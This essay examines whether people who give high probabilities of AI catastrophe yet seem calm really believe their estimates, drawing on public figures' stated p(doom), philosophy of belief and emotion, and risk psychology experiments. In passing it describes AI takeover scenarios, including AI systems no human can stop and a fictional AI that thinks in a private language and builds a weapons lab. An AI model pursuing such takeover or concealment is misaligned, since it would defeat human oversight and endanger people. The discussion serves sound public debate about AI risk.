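# Whether a calm manner shows that people do not believe their own estimates of AI catastrophe

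## What a stated probability of doom is, and what it means to doubt its sincerity

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction or a comparably bad and permanent outcome, such as people losing control of their future. In mathematics, p(X) means the probability of X. AI researchers have compared these estimates for years, but a much wider public learned of them in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and warned that the leading laboratories were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend), publicly backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe" it could happen. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks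 containment* (2026), many people took Hubinger's post for a blunder or for marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public.

Hubinger uses "earnestly" to try to counter a common suspicion. Some people put the chance of catastrophe at 10, 50 or 99 percent and show no visible distress. Critics, and sometimes people inside the field, infer from this calm that the speakers do not really believe their own numbers. Whether that inference is sound depends on what the numbers and "really believe" mean, and people on both sides use these terms loosely.

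### What the number covers

Philosophers call the strength of a person's belief a credence, and express it as a probability from 0 (certain that the belief is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). Someone with a credence of 0.3 in rain tomorrow is as confident of rain as of drawing a red ball at random from a bag of three red balls and seven black ones. A p(doom) is a public report of a person's credence in AI catastrophe. It can differ from their actual credence because people can misstate their credences on purpose or misjudge them.

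The outcome that counts as "doom" varies from speaker to speaker. Some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of control over society, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). One person can also give several figures, any of which could be quoted as their p(doom). In 2023 Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, gave a 20 percent chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labor obsolete, and a 46 percent chance that humanity has by then irreversibly messed up its future in some way. Both figures appear in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

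Time spans vary as well. Christiano, by then on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave three more figures in November 2026. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports a lecture in Toronto in which he called an AI takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if developers go as fast as they can. By takeover he meant that AI systems are in charge and no human can stop them. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk of takeover over the next year was closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes him as giving a chance of perhaps 20 percent that AI will end a listener's normal life within a year, through death, enslavement or collateral damage. These figures are compatible because the first covers a longer period and the third includes collateral damage, which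 can happen without a takeover.

Such details get lost quickly. Wilkins opens by restating the three-year coin flip as odds for "the next year or so". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" and a few lines later writes of AI destroying humanity by 2030. Judging whether a speaker's manner fits an estimate requires knowing what the speaker estimated, including the time frame.

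There is also a hidden condition in most of these figures, namely what people do about the danger. Suppose that AI developers will either race or hold back. Then

p(doom) = p(doom given a race) × p(race) + p(doom given restraint) × p(restraint).

A speaker who thinks a race and restraint are equally likely, and who puts the danger at 50 percent in a race and 10 percent under restraint, has a p(doom) of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.3, or 30 percent. Another speaker may say 30 percent because she thinks the danger is the same whatever anyone does. They give the same number but disagree about whether restraint would help. *If Anyone Builds It* objects to single figures for this reason, since a high number can mean that the speaker thinks the world cannot prevent the catastrophe or that it could but won't. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, relied on the same distinction in 2025 when he called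 the underlying risk "actually pretty high" but was optimistic about p(doom), because he thought a higher risk would make humanity likelier to rally against it (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2025).

### Who has given which number

Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist at the top of the range, has put the chance of doom at 99.99 percent, as Axios reports. Yudkowsky and Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, are not far below him. Soares is so sure of the outcome that he objected to the word "risk" in an interview for *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview*. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, is much lower and much less sure. *'Godfather of AI' says AI is like a cute tiger cub* (Nolan, 2025) reported that he called his best-known figure a "wild guess" when he gave it in 2025. *The Problem*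 (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) cites two other figures from Hinton: 10 percent over twenty years, which he would give if he were advising governments, and more than 50 percent, which is what he "actually" thinks.

Leaders of AI laboratories differ in whether they will give a number. Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave one in 2025 but said he hated the term "p(doom)", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). Shontell's *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (2026) put Amodei's figure at 10 to 25 percent. Sam Altman of OpenAI called even a 10 percent risk of extinction unacceptable, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman Won't Do IPO This Year, Calls AI Extinction Risk 'Unacceptable'* (2026). When asked whether the risk was that high, he said he did not know how anyone could make such an estimate. Lila Ibrahim, chief AI readiness officer at Google DeepMind,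 would say only that the risk was "not zero" in an interview for Royle's *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out* (2026).

| Person | Figure | What it covers | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.99% | Doom, not further defined | reported September 2026 | Axios |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 99.5% | Superintelligent AI kills everyone | reported 2025 | *The AI doomers are not making an argument* |
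| Nate Soares | above 95% | The same | 2025 | *The AI doomers are not making an argument* |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | 70% | "AI doom", not further defined | 2023 | If Anyone Builds It |
| Geoffrey Hinton | more than 50% | "The existential threat", no time span | April 2024 | Bensinger and colleagues |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | AI takes control from humans | April 2025 | Nolan |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | September 2025 | Axios |
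| Elon Musk, xAI | 10–20% | Doom, not further defined | reported September 2026 | Shontell |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | over 10% | Human extinction within ten years | September 2026 | Axios |
| Paul Christiano, OpenAI Foundation board | about 50% | Takeover within three years, at full speed | November 2026 | Wells |
| Paul Christiano | nearer 10% than 1% | Takeover within one year | November 2026 | Patel |
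| Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind | "not zero" | Human extinction | August 2026 | Royle |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | none | Human extinction | September 2026 | Reuters |

These estimates vary so widely that most of them must be far from correct, even allowing for people's different definitions. Shendruk goes further, arguing that no data support any of the figures and that the percent sign makes them look more authoritative than they are. Hinton more or less agrees. Axios quotes him telling CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is giving a gut feeling.

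Whether an estimate is correct is a separate question from whether the speaker believes it. A man who is sure that his lottery ticket will win believes something false, and a salesman who invents a failure rate may be right by luck. A person can honestly report a gut feeling even if it may be a poor forecast. But loose estimates limit how precisely we can test sincerity. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, accepted a range of "more than 10 percent and less than 90 percent" in 2023. A reasonable test of his sincerity is whether he believes the chance of catastrophe is large, not whether he lives as though it were 50 percent rather than 40.

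### Demeanor, felt emotion and conduct

People who make the charge of disbelief start from what they can see, and they tend to confuse three things. The first is demeanor, which is what a person's face, voice and choice of words show others about their emotional state. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* is commenting on demeanor when it describes Amodei as giving his figure "blithely". The second is felt emotion, which is what the person feels, whether or not it shows. Listeners could know what the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio felt only because he chose to tell them in 2023, when he asked people to convince him that there was no need to worry, because he would be so much happier.

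Conduct is what a person does, such as which job they take, what they campaign for and how they spend their money. Wilkins asks why researchers who believe their company's products could wipe out humanity do not spend every waking hour ripping the wires out of the walls. This is a complaint about conduct, so Christiano could not have answered it by showing distress during his lecture.

A person can act in a way that fits a serious risk while reporting little fear of it. The mathematician Timothy Gowers agreed in 2026 to advise a new institute for AI safety. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explains that he did not feel as concerned as its founder, and that his habitual anxiety had been about climate change. He agreed because the stakes were high and he did not know how worried he *ought* to be. Those who doubt that people believe their own estimates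 usually infer a lack of fear from a calm voice, then a lack of belief from the lack of fear, and they need to defend each inference separately.

### Five things "they don't really believe it" can mean

Nora, an invented researcher, is on a conference panel when the moderator asks for her p(doom). "Thirty percent," she says matter-of-factly, and pours herself some water. A man in the audience mutters that she doesn't really believe it.

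He may mean that she is lying. An assertion is sincere if the speaker takes herself to believe it, and not if she is lying or performing. On this reading Nora's credence is, say, 2 percent, and she states a larger figure because it brings her invitations, funding, or customers impressed by a powerful product. She sounds calm because she sees nothing to fear. People who took Hubinger's post for marketing read him this way. A speaker could also understate her credence, though people seldom suspect this. Someone whose credence is 60 percent might say 30 to avoid sounding mad. Hinton's lower figure for governments may be an example, although it also covers a definite period and his higher one does not.

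Nora may instead have picked up her number from the people around her. In that case she is not lying, but she repeats the figure without reasoning of her own to support it, as most people would repeat the distance to the sun. Insiders make this complaint too. *If Anyone Builds It* describes people in Silicon Valley trading their p(doom)s "a bit like baseball cards" at parties, as though the numbers belonged to a science fiction story. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander listed figures from 2 percent to over 90 percent among people who worried about AI, and put the average for those working in alignment at about 30 percent. Nora's answer would have matched that average. The match is weaker evidence against her than it looks, because Alexander's own figure was about 33 percent and he argued for it at length. Asking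 Nora why she does not say 5 percent would be a better test of whether she has her own reasons for the figure.

She might have a good answer to that, but a subtler doubt is that she has only belief in belief, meaning that she thinks she believes the number, or thinks she ought to, without expecting the world to be that way. She has gone through the arguments and found no hole in them, but when asked to describe the year 2045, she talks about grown children and a paid-off house and doesn't mention a three-in-ten chance of catastrophe. If so, she sounds calm because she doesn't expect a catastrophe to happen.

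A milder critic would accept that Nora believes her estimate but deny that she fully believes it, since a full belief shapes a person's expectations, conduct and feelings as well as what they say. On this view, her credence really is 0.3, and it guides her forecasts and led her to her job, but it does not frighten her. The philosopher Tamar Gendler coined the word "alief" for an automatic, habitual response that can conflict with what a person believes. Nora believes there is a 30 percent chance of catastrophe, and after some fifteen thousand uneventful mornings, she has an alief that tomorrow will be much like today.

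Nora may also believe her estimate and not care. Perhaps she is indifferent to what happens to other people, or perhaps she thinks a 70 percent chance of a splendid future is worth the risk. TechRadar's account of Amodei is closer to this view. It suggests that he finds catastrophe unlikely enough to be unconcerned, and it does not question his 25 percent estimate. If this is what the man in the third row has in mind, he is objecting to Nora's values, which is a more serious complaint than "she doesn't really believe it."

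Nora looks and sounds the same in all of these cases, and she would also look and sound the same if she believed the number, dreaded it, and had answered the same question at forty conferences. Evidence against one reading does not always count against another. If Nora had given up a large salary because of the risk, few people would still call her a liar, but she might have done it because everyone she knows was doing it.

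## The case that calm people do not believe their numbers

The man in the audience gave no reasons for doubting Nora. The strongest case he could have made has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People who expect everyone they love to die soon are nearly always distressed.
2. People that distressed nearly always show it sooner or later.
3. The people who give high estimates of AI catastrophe have discussed it in public for years and show little distress.
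4. So most of them probably do not expect it.

The hedges strengthen the argument, because a single calm believer would refute a version that said "always". Suppose that 90 percent of people who expect such a catastrophe are distressed, and that 90 percent of distressed people let it show. Then 81 percent of believers (0.9 × 0.9) show distress, and about one in five looks calm. Nora could easily be one of them. A whole field of calm believers would be much harder to explain, unless they shared something that kept them calm, such as temperament or professional habit.

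The word "expect" fits Yudkowsky, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99.5 percent, better than Hinton, who puts it at 10 to 20 percent. But people also fear outcomes they think are unlikely. In *Why People Who Believe in God Fear Death*, the philosopher Scott Hill imagines someone forced to play Russian roulette for a million dollars. With one bullet in a six-shot revolver, the chance of death is about 17 percent. The player will probably survive and be rich, but is still terrified. Hinton's estimate for humanity is similar, so a critic can also ask why he is calm, although the roulette player learns his fate at once and Hinton may wait decades.

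### Calm speakers and the critics who doubt them

It is easy to find people who describe AI catastrophe calmly. In September 2025, Soares gave an interview for The Spectator's *Why we must pull the plug on superintelligence*, whose writer found him "softly spoken". Soares said his best guess was that a child born today is more likely to die by AI than to finish high school. In David Kushner's *How A.I. Could Reincarnate Your Dead Grandparents — or Wipe Out Your Kids*, Yudkowsky explains that bacteria made of diamond could hide in people's blood until everybody "just immediately falls over dead" in the same second. He calls this the "prototypical visualization", much as an engineer might describe how bridges usually fail.

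Listeners can be as calm as the speaker. According to *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025), a New York Times article, Yudkowsky told its reporter when they first met that there was a 99.5 percent chance AI would kill the reporter. The reporter "didn't take it personally", though a patient who heard the same odds from a doctor would.

Matt Ball's blog post *No one truly believes in God ... or the Singularity* (2026) compares people who predict that AI will soon kill everyone, or make humans obsolete, with people who say they believe in heaven. Ball writes that he has felt extraordinary ecstasy, and that if he really thought death would bring that feeling forever, he would yearn to die, and his joy for a dead friend would offset his sadness. He concludes that religious people don't truly believe, since they don't yearn for death. He says the same of the AI "doomers", who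 in his view live as they did five, ten or twenty years ago.

Ball accuses the forecasters of belief in belief, not of lying. His comparison with religious people is loose, because he judges them by what they feel and AI forecasters by how they live. His post therefore supports the argument from calm only if people who lack the feelings also lack the conduct, and vice versa. He also says that none of the forecasters have changed their lives, but Coxon's resignation from Anthropic six months later is one counterexample.

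Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told The Spectator that people such as Yudkowsky and Altman resemble the charlatans who once came to small towns, announced the end of the world and pocketed the money. "They're just making shit up," he said. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* makes a similar complaint about people whose "AI panic is their product, their main career, and their source of income", and gives Yudkowsky as an example. The Substack essay *AI Doomer Doublethink* accepts that some of these people are true believers and calls the rest grifters.

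Brooks bases his view mainly on the technology. He thinks that nobody knows how to make machines intelligent, and that anyone chased by a killer robot need only shut a door. If he were right, the warnings would be false, but that wouldn't make them insincere. Income is a better reason for suspicion, because it gives people a motive to exaggerate. But people can make a living from a danger they believe in, as fire inspectors do, and the careers of Soares and Yudkowsky don't suggest a search for easy money. Soares used to be a software engineer at Google. Yudkowsky set out to build AI and once looked forward to living alongside superintelligence. Soares told The Spectator that ten or fifteen years ago people considered it "weird" to talk about AI safety. Money may still matter to them now that they have a book to sell.

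A calm manner is odd evidence of fraud, because someone who sells panic has good reason to look panicked. Brooks himself complains of too much excitement. He says that everyone wants to "get tingly" about machines that will kill us all, and calls it a fetish. His complaint is closer to an accusation of belief in belief than of lying. People enjoy horror films because they expect to be safe afterwards, and people who enjoy talking about extinction may also expect to be safe.

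### People who notice the missing fear in themselves

Some people who warn about AI catastrophe agree that the fear is missing. In *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, a 2016 TED talk, the writer and neuroscientist Sam Harris promised to describe a future that was "both terrifying and likely to occur", then predicted that most of his listeners would find it "kind of cool". Davey (2016), in *Sam Harris TED Talk*, quotes his complaint that people "seem unable to marshal an appropriate emotional response" to the danger. Harris included himself among them. He called this a failure of intuition, so he blamed the feelings and thought the belief was sound.

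Hinton described something similar in an interview for The Diary Of A CEO's *Godfather of AI* (2025). One can see the threat intellectually, he said, but "I haven't come to terms with it emotionally yet." At 77 he was not worried for himself, but he didn't like to think about what could happen to his children, nephews and nieces, because it could be awful. This is a good example of partial belief, but it doesn't fully support his critics' case. Hinton says he avoids the subject, not that he feels no dread, and people seldom avoid thinking about things that don't upset them.

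The host of the same program also played a clip in which Elon Musk asked himself why he should keep working so hard if AI will be able to do it all. Musk said he needs a "deliberate suspension of disbelief" to stay motivated. He was talking about work, not extinction, but he too described setting aside a belief because it would otherwise discourage him.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has given the most detailed account of the gap between accepting that AI is dangerous and being able to picture the danger. He laughed when he first heard about it in 2013, at something like a picnic. The arguments later persuaded him that it was serious. He associated nuclear war with charred cities, and pandemics with hazmat suits and body bags, but AI brought almost nothing to mind. Late one night at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research center in Oxford, he asked someone passing through the kitchen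 how to imagine AI killing people, and the person answered "whirling knives".

Carlsmith used to regard this as an important warning. A gut feeling can be right when an argument is wrong, so if he still expected ordinary life at a gut level, perhaps he had made a mistake in his reasoning. He now trusts his gut less about AI, but he still thinks that people who profess a belief without feeling or acting on it should "stop and wonder". The critics conclude from a lack of fear that someone doesn't hold the belief, whereas Carlsmith took it as a reason to ask whether the belief was true. Someone who followed his old advice might lower her estimate from 30 percent to 15 and sincerely believe each number when she gave it.

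He also reports that many of the people he met in the field were not viscerally afraid, and that most of them, as far as he could tell, were not suppressing fear to protect their mental health. This makes it hard to explain all of the calm as self-control. But he also met people who were frightened and depressed, so the claim that people who predict catastrophe show little distress is true of only some of them.

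The Spectator reports that a user of a web forum Yudkowsky founded in 2009 suggested that a future superintelligence might torture forever anyone who had not worked to create it. Yudkowsky deleted the post and said that users were having nightmares and even nervous breakdowns. Eternal torture is a different threat from extinction, and the users were worried about their own guilt as well as about the machine, but an abstract argument about a hypothetical AI did terrify some people in this circle. Critics can use the story to ask why the argument that AI threatens extinction, which its supporters consider far stronger, leaves so many of them calm.

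### Believers who mourn

Philosophers have long debated, mostly about religion, whether people's feelings can show that they don't really believe what they say. The best-known argument comes from Georges Rey of the University of Maryland. In *Meta-atheism* (2009), he proposes that many Western adults who know some science and sincerely say they believe in God are deceiving themselves, and that at some level they think the claim is false.

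Part of Rey's evidence is how people mourn. He imagines a loving, religious couple who are both seriously ill. In one version, the wife leaves for a luxurious convalescent hospital, where her husband will join her in two years. In the other, she is about to die, and doctors have told him that he will die in two years. Rey argues that if the husband really believed they would meet in heaven, he should be even gladder in the second case, since eternal bliss is better than a nice hospital. Rey bets that he would instead grieve like anyone else.

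Rey distinguishes this from lying, because his mourner thinks that he believes and is wrong about himself. The argument thus supports the charge of belief in belief. Rey cites John Stuart Mill as a forerunner, who wrote of "dead beliefs" that Christians hold "just up to the point to which it is usual to act upon them". The philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen, whom Hill quotes, adds that factual beliefs guide people in every setting, but religious attitudes tend to stop guiding them outside religious settings. A critic of Nora would say that her 30 percent estimate guides her on conference panels but not when she applies for a mortgage.

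Hill wrote his paper to answer Rey, and defends the mourners in three ways. First, he argues that evolution gave people a fear of death so deep that belief cannot remove it. He borrows Gendler's example of a transparent walkway over the Grand Canyon, where many visitors cling to the edges even though they say they know it is safe. Grief has a similar origin, since young children and animals with no concept of death grieve over even brief separations. Second, a confident believer may dwell on a small chance of hell or of no afterlife at all. Third, even a happy ending can involve a loss. A widower in his twenties may have fifty years alone ahead of him, and on the traditional Christian view the woman he meets again will no longer be his wife and will have changed radically. Hill, whose own father had recently died, writes that the separation itself hurt, whatever might come afterwards.

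Some of these replies help Nora more than others, because her case is the reverse of the mourner's. He feels more grief than his belief seems to warrant, while she feels less fear than hers seems to warrant. The walkway example shows that people can feel fear without believing they are in danger, but the reverse needs separate evidence. Hill's point about small chances favors Nora's critics, since anyone who would worry about a 5 percent chance of hell should worry about a 30 percent chance of extinction. His account of grief is more useful to her. If separation triggers grief, a forecast will not, and Nora has not been separated from her children, who are asleep upstairs.

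A bigger obstacle to applying Rey's argument to AI is that it relies on the truth being obvious. Rey thinks God's nonexistence is so obvious that intelligent believers must know it at some level, and he offers their grief as one of many signs that they do. No comparable claim about AI is obvious. Well-informed people give figures from 2 percent to 99.99 percent, so a critic cannot assume that Nora secretly knows the danger to be imaginary.

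Another of Rey's tests, which suits AI forecasts rather well, is whether people take questions of detail seriously, as they do with ordinary beliefs. Someone who thinks that O. J. Simpson committed murder will happily discuss how he got to the airport in time. When Rey asks religious people exactly how God brought about light, they tend to giggle, as though he had asked what Hamlet ate for breakfast. Yudkowsky and Soares do fairly well by this standard. The Spectator describes a story in their book about an AI called Sable, which runs on 200,000 chips, thinks in a private language and builds a biological weapons laboratory in a remote barn. A novelist could invent such details without believing them. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that a real superintelligence would probably use technology that nobody has thought of, which sounds like the appeals to mystery that Rey dislikes. But people can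 be sure of an outcome without knowing how it will happen, as a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess champion.

In *Rey's Meta-Atheism*, a reply to an earlier version of the argument, Berčić (2005) accepts Rey's principle that absence of evidence is evidence of absence, but thinks it depends on context. The same applies to distress, whose absence means more at a hospital bedside than on a conference panel. Berčić also recommends studying how religion forms part of people's identities, as when they say that they *are* Catholics or Muslims. If a p(doom) works in the same way, Nora's 30 percent may identify her to her colleagues as one of them. That would support the suspicion that she picked up the number from the people around her, and her feelings would have little to do with it.

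Rey also does not say that people *ought* to feel bad. He writes that depression is not the conclusion of any argument, and that "failing to be depressed even by the worst news in the world isn't irrational". He was discussing the thought that life is meaningless, and he grants that suffering and death depress most people. So a critic who follows Rey may call Nora's calm unusual and wonder what explains it, but has no grounds for calling it unreasonable.

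### Would the end of humanity devastate people?

The argument from calm begins with a claim about how people react to the prospect of losing everyone, which some theories of emotion and value support. According to the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, an emotion is a judgment of value, so to fear for one's children is to judge that something of great importance in one's life is under threat. If she is right, a person who feels no fear has not made that judgment, whatever she tells an audience. The visitors on the glass walkway are a problem for this theory. They are afraid but judge that they are safe, so the theory implies that they contradict themselves.

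In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) ties feeling to value more loosely. He says that valuing something normally means believing it is valuable, being susceptible to various emotions about it depending on the context, thinking those emotions are deserved, and seeing reasons to act on its behalf. Someone can be susceptible to an emotion without feeling it all the time, so Nora could be liable to terror when she puts her daughter to bed and feel nothing on stage. Scheffler's account also allows another explanation of her calm. If fear for other people requires both believing that they are in danger and valuing them, Nora's lack of fear could mean that she doesn't value them enough. The critic would then be objecting to her values again, not to her estimate.

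Scheffler asks readers to suppose they know that they will live a normal life span, but that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after they die. He thinks most people would feel "profound dismay", and many would lose interest in their work. A scientist looking for a cure for cancer, for instance, might see little point in finding one that would help patients for only a few years.

Much of that dismay would be for loved ones who die young. To set it aside, Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no woman has given birth for more than 25 years. Nobody has to die early, but no more children will be born. Scheffler finds it plausible that apathy and despair would be widespread. He uses "afterlife" to mean other people's lives after one's own death. His "afterlife conjecture" is that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many activities,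 see less reason to pursue them and become emotionally detached from them.

If the conjecture is true, people can't defend the calm by pointing out that everyone now alive will die anyway and that no world leader calls a crisis meeting about it. Scheffler argues that people would treat the end of humanity as a catastrophe even though they accept that they and everyone they know will die. He doesn't think surprise explains the difference, because he expects people who grew up knowing they were the last generation to lack confidence from the outset in what they did. By the same reasoning, two decades of thinking about extinction should not have made Yudkowsky comfortable with it.

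Scheffler admits that all of this is speculation, and that guesses about how people would react to such scenarios may be unreliable and cannot be verified. He therefore stipulates that the conjecture is true. Gray (2017), in *Scheffler’s “Afterlife Conjecture” is Not That Compelling*, argues that value and meaning might survive both of Scheffler's scenarios. Nobody can settle the matter by observation, because no one has lived in a world that was certain to end soon.

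Scheffler's people know that the end is coming and can do nothing about it, which is why the cancer researcher loses heart. AI researchers are in a different position. Nora thinks that there is a 70 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe and that her work might improve it, so the danger gives her more reason to work. Even Soares thinks that people can save themselves by ending the race to build superintelligence. Besides, Scheffler predicts dismay that turns into listlessness, and a listless person doesn't look panicked. The narrator of James's novel describes lassitude and a vague malaise, and someone in that condition might sound much like Nora on a conference panel.

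The same narrator says that two kinds of people escape the general gloom: those who lack imagination and those so egotistical that no outside catastrophe can affect them. Both know that humanity is dying out. A critic who relies on Scheffler therefore has as much reason to suspect that Nora lacks imagination or is coldhearted as to suspect that she doesn't believe her own estimate.

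## The reply that fear does not follow probability

Many psychologists would defend Nora by attributing her calm to something like a lack of imagination. They think how much people fear an outcome depends mainly on how clearly they picture it and how soon they expect it, and much less on how likely they think it is. A man who can't sleep before a flight may put the chance of a crash at one in ten million, while Nora puts the chance of catastrophe at three in ten and sleeps well. If fear can differ this easily from estimated probability, her calm is weak evidence about whether she believes her estimate.

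*Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001), a review of research on how people respond to danger, is the standard statement of this view. It proposes that people judge a risk by how bad and how likely the outcome is, and at the same time have an immediate feeling about it, such as fear or dread. The feeling depends partly on things that hardly affect the judgment, so the two can differ. Many people are terrified of plane crashes, which they know to be very unlikely, but feel little fear of car accidents, which are more likely. Nora is more like the driver than the frightened flyer, because the driver accepts that the danger is real and isn't afraid.

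### Waiting for a shock

The most direct evidence comes from experiments in which people wait for an electric shock. The experimenter states the chance of a shock, starts a countdown, and measures the participant's heart rate and skin conductance, which rises with sweat. Loewenstein and colleagues cite four such experiments from the 1970s, including one by Monat, Averill and Lazarus in 1972. Loewenstein and colleagues report that the probability of a shock made no difference to arousal unless it was zero, although other work found that people reacted more to the prospect of a stronger shock. *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice* (Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz, 2014) reports that in one of the four experiments, participants' heart rates did not depend on whether the chance was 50 or 100 percent. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that fear may respond to the possibility of harm and not to its probability.

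People's reports of their own worry fit this fairly well. Weber and Hsee, who co-wrote that review, asked people how much they would pay for risky investments and how worried they would be while waiting for the result. The prices changed with the probability of a loss, but the worry changed much less.

A later experiment, reported in *Computations of uncertainty mediate acute stress responses in humans* (De Berker, Rutledge and colleagues, 2016), found that probability does affect stress. In it, 45 people each guessed 320 times whether a snake was hiding under a rock on a screen. Every snake came with a painful shock to the left hand. The odds changed every 26 to 38 trials, so participants had to keep re-estimating them. They were most stressed when they thought the chance of a shock was 50 percent, and less stressed as they became surer either way. Their pupil size and skin conductance followed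 the same pattern.

De Berker and colleagues measure this kind of uncertainty as p × (1 − p), where p is the participant's own estimate of the chance of a shock. The result is 0.25 for an estimate of 50 percent, 0.21 for Nora's 30 percent, and about 0.005 for both Yudkowsky's 99.5 percent and a confident skeptic's 0.5 percent. If fear of extinction worked like this, Yudkowsky would be much calmer than Nora and no more stressed than the skeptic. His calm would then be consistent with his estimate, but the experiment doesn't show that fear of extinction does work this way. People who are sure of a brief shock can brace themselves and get it over with, which isn't possible with extinction.

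These results undermine one inference that critics might make, that if one person is less frightened than another, she thinks catastrophe is less likely. Defenders of the calm tend to overlook that the results also help the critics. In the countdown experiments, people reacted at every probability above zero. If fear depends on whether a danger is possible rather than on how likely it is, then Hinton's 10 to 20 percent should be enough to cause it, and critics can ask why so many people with estimates at least that high seem unafraid.

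### What people pay to avoid a 1 percent chance

Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, looked at people's choices instead of their heartbeats. They asked people to imagine an experiment that carried some chance of a short, painful but harmless electric shock, and to say how much they would pay to avoid taking part. Other people answered the same question about a chance of losing $20. The median answers were:

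| Outcome | To avoid a 1% chance | To avoid a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

The chance of a shock rose 99-fold, but the amount people would pay to avoid it rose by less than half. Someone who would pay $10 to avoid a 99 percent chance would, in strict proportion, pay about ten cents to avoid a 1 percent chance. The typical answer was about $7, seventy times as much.

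In *Probability Neglect* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who named this pattern, argues that when an outcome stirs strong emotions, people focus on how bad it would be and think too little about how likely it is. He says probability still affects them, but far less than standard theories of choice predict. He also thinks people can neglect probability without strong emotion. In one study he describes, people offered about the same insurance premium against a risk of one in 100,000 as against a risk of one in ten million, presumably because both seemed small.

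However, the shock experiment measured prices rather than feelings, and each person considered only one probability, with nothing to compare it to. Pachur and colleagues addressed the second problem by testing the same people repeatedly. They asked 40 students in Basel how much extra they would pay for a drug that didn't cause a certain side effect, such as fever, insomnia or memory loss. The students then chose between pairs of drugs with different chances of different side effects, and between pairs of gambles in which the sums they had named replaced the side effects.

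Suppose a student would pay 20 francs to avoid fever and 25 to avoid insomnia. One drug has a 15 percent chance of causing fever, and another has a 10 percent chance of causing insomnia. The expected losses are 3 francs (0.15 × 20) and 2.5 francs (0.10 × 25), so by her own valuations she should risk the insomnia. If she ignores the probabilities and only avoids the worse outcome, she will risk the fever. When the options had different expected values, students chose the better one 61 percent of the time with money and 49 percent with side effects. In a further study, Pachur and colleagues tracked which information people looked at and found that they attended less to the probabilities when the outcomes were emotional.

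*Valuing Money and Things* (McGraw, Shafir and Todorov, 2010) points out that people can easily combine a sum of money with a probability because money is a number, but most other outcomes, such as a fever, are not numbers. This is a serious alternative to the explanation from emotion, but it makes little difference in Nora's case because extinction isn't a number either.

An experiment at Emory University Hospital in Atlanta fits this reply less well. In it, 37 people received real shocks and made 60 choices each between a stronger but less likely shock and a weaker but more likely one. They gave probabilities about as much weight as people in other studies had when thinking about hypothetical losses of money. On the median estimate, a five-in-six chance of a shock counted for about three times as much as a one-in-six chance. Strict proportion would make it five times, so people were somewhat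 insensitive to probability, but far less so than the prices of $7 and $10 suggest. Seeing two options side by side may have made them more sensitive, and so may having felt the shocks. People who compare AI forecasts for a living also see many probabilities side by side, so their judgments may follow probability more closely than those of someone asked once about an imaginary shock.

Feelings seem to track the number of victims as poorly as they track probability. Hsee and Rottenstreich (2004), in *Music, pandas, and muggers*, distinguish between valuing something by calculation, where each addition counts for about as much as the last, and valuing it by feeling, where the quantity makes little difference. Paul Slovic and Daniel Västfjäll have argued that compassion can even shrink as numbers grow, so that people feel more for one child in need than for several. This explains why the thought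 of eight billion deaths doesn't feel eight billion times worse than the thought of one. But the case against Nora began with people who expect everyone *they love* to die, and it never depended on the eight billion. Nora's daughter is a single child with a name and a face, the kind of victim for whom people feel most.

### Pictures, dates and surprises

To explain why Nora feels no fear, and not just why her fear fails to grow with her estimate, her defenders need to say what produces fear. Loewenstein and colleagues emphasize mental images. They borrow an example in which a reader learns either that Jack "sustained fatal injuries in an auto accident" or that a truck rolled onto his car and crushed his skull. Jack dies in both versions, but the second is much more upsetting. In another study they cite, people would pay more for flight insurance that covered death from terrorism than for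 insurance that covered death from any cause, although the second policy includes terrorism. Floods are harder to picture, and flood insurance is notoriously hard to sell even with large subsidies. People who have been in a flood, or know someone who has, are more likely to buy it. This remains true after researchers control for how likely people think another flood is, so the experience does more than change their estimates.

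AI catastrophe is unusually hard to picture, as Carlsmith found. Yudkowsky's diamond bacteria are more specific than whirling knives, but they involve no illness, no wreckage and nobody left to grieve. He and Soares also doubt that anyone can guess the real method. Someone who agrees with them has reason to expect disaster but can't picture how it would happen, so we should expect her to be less afraid than someone who lives below a cracked dam.

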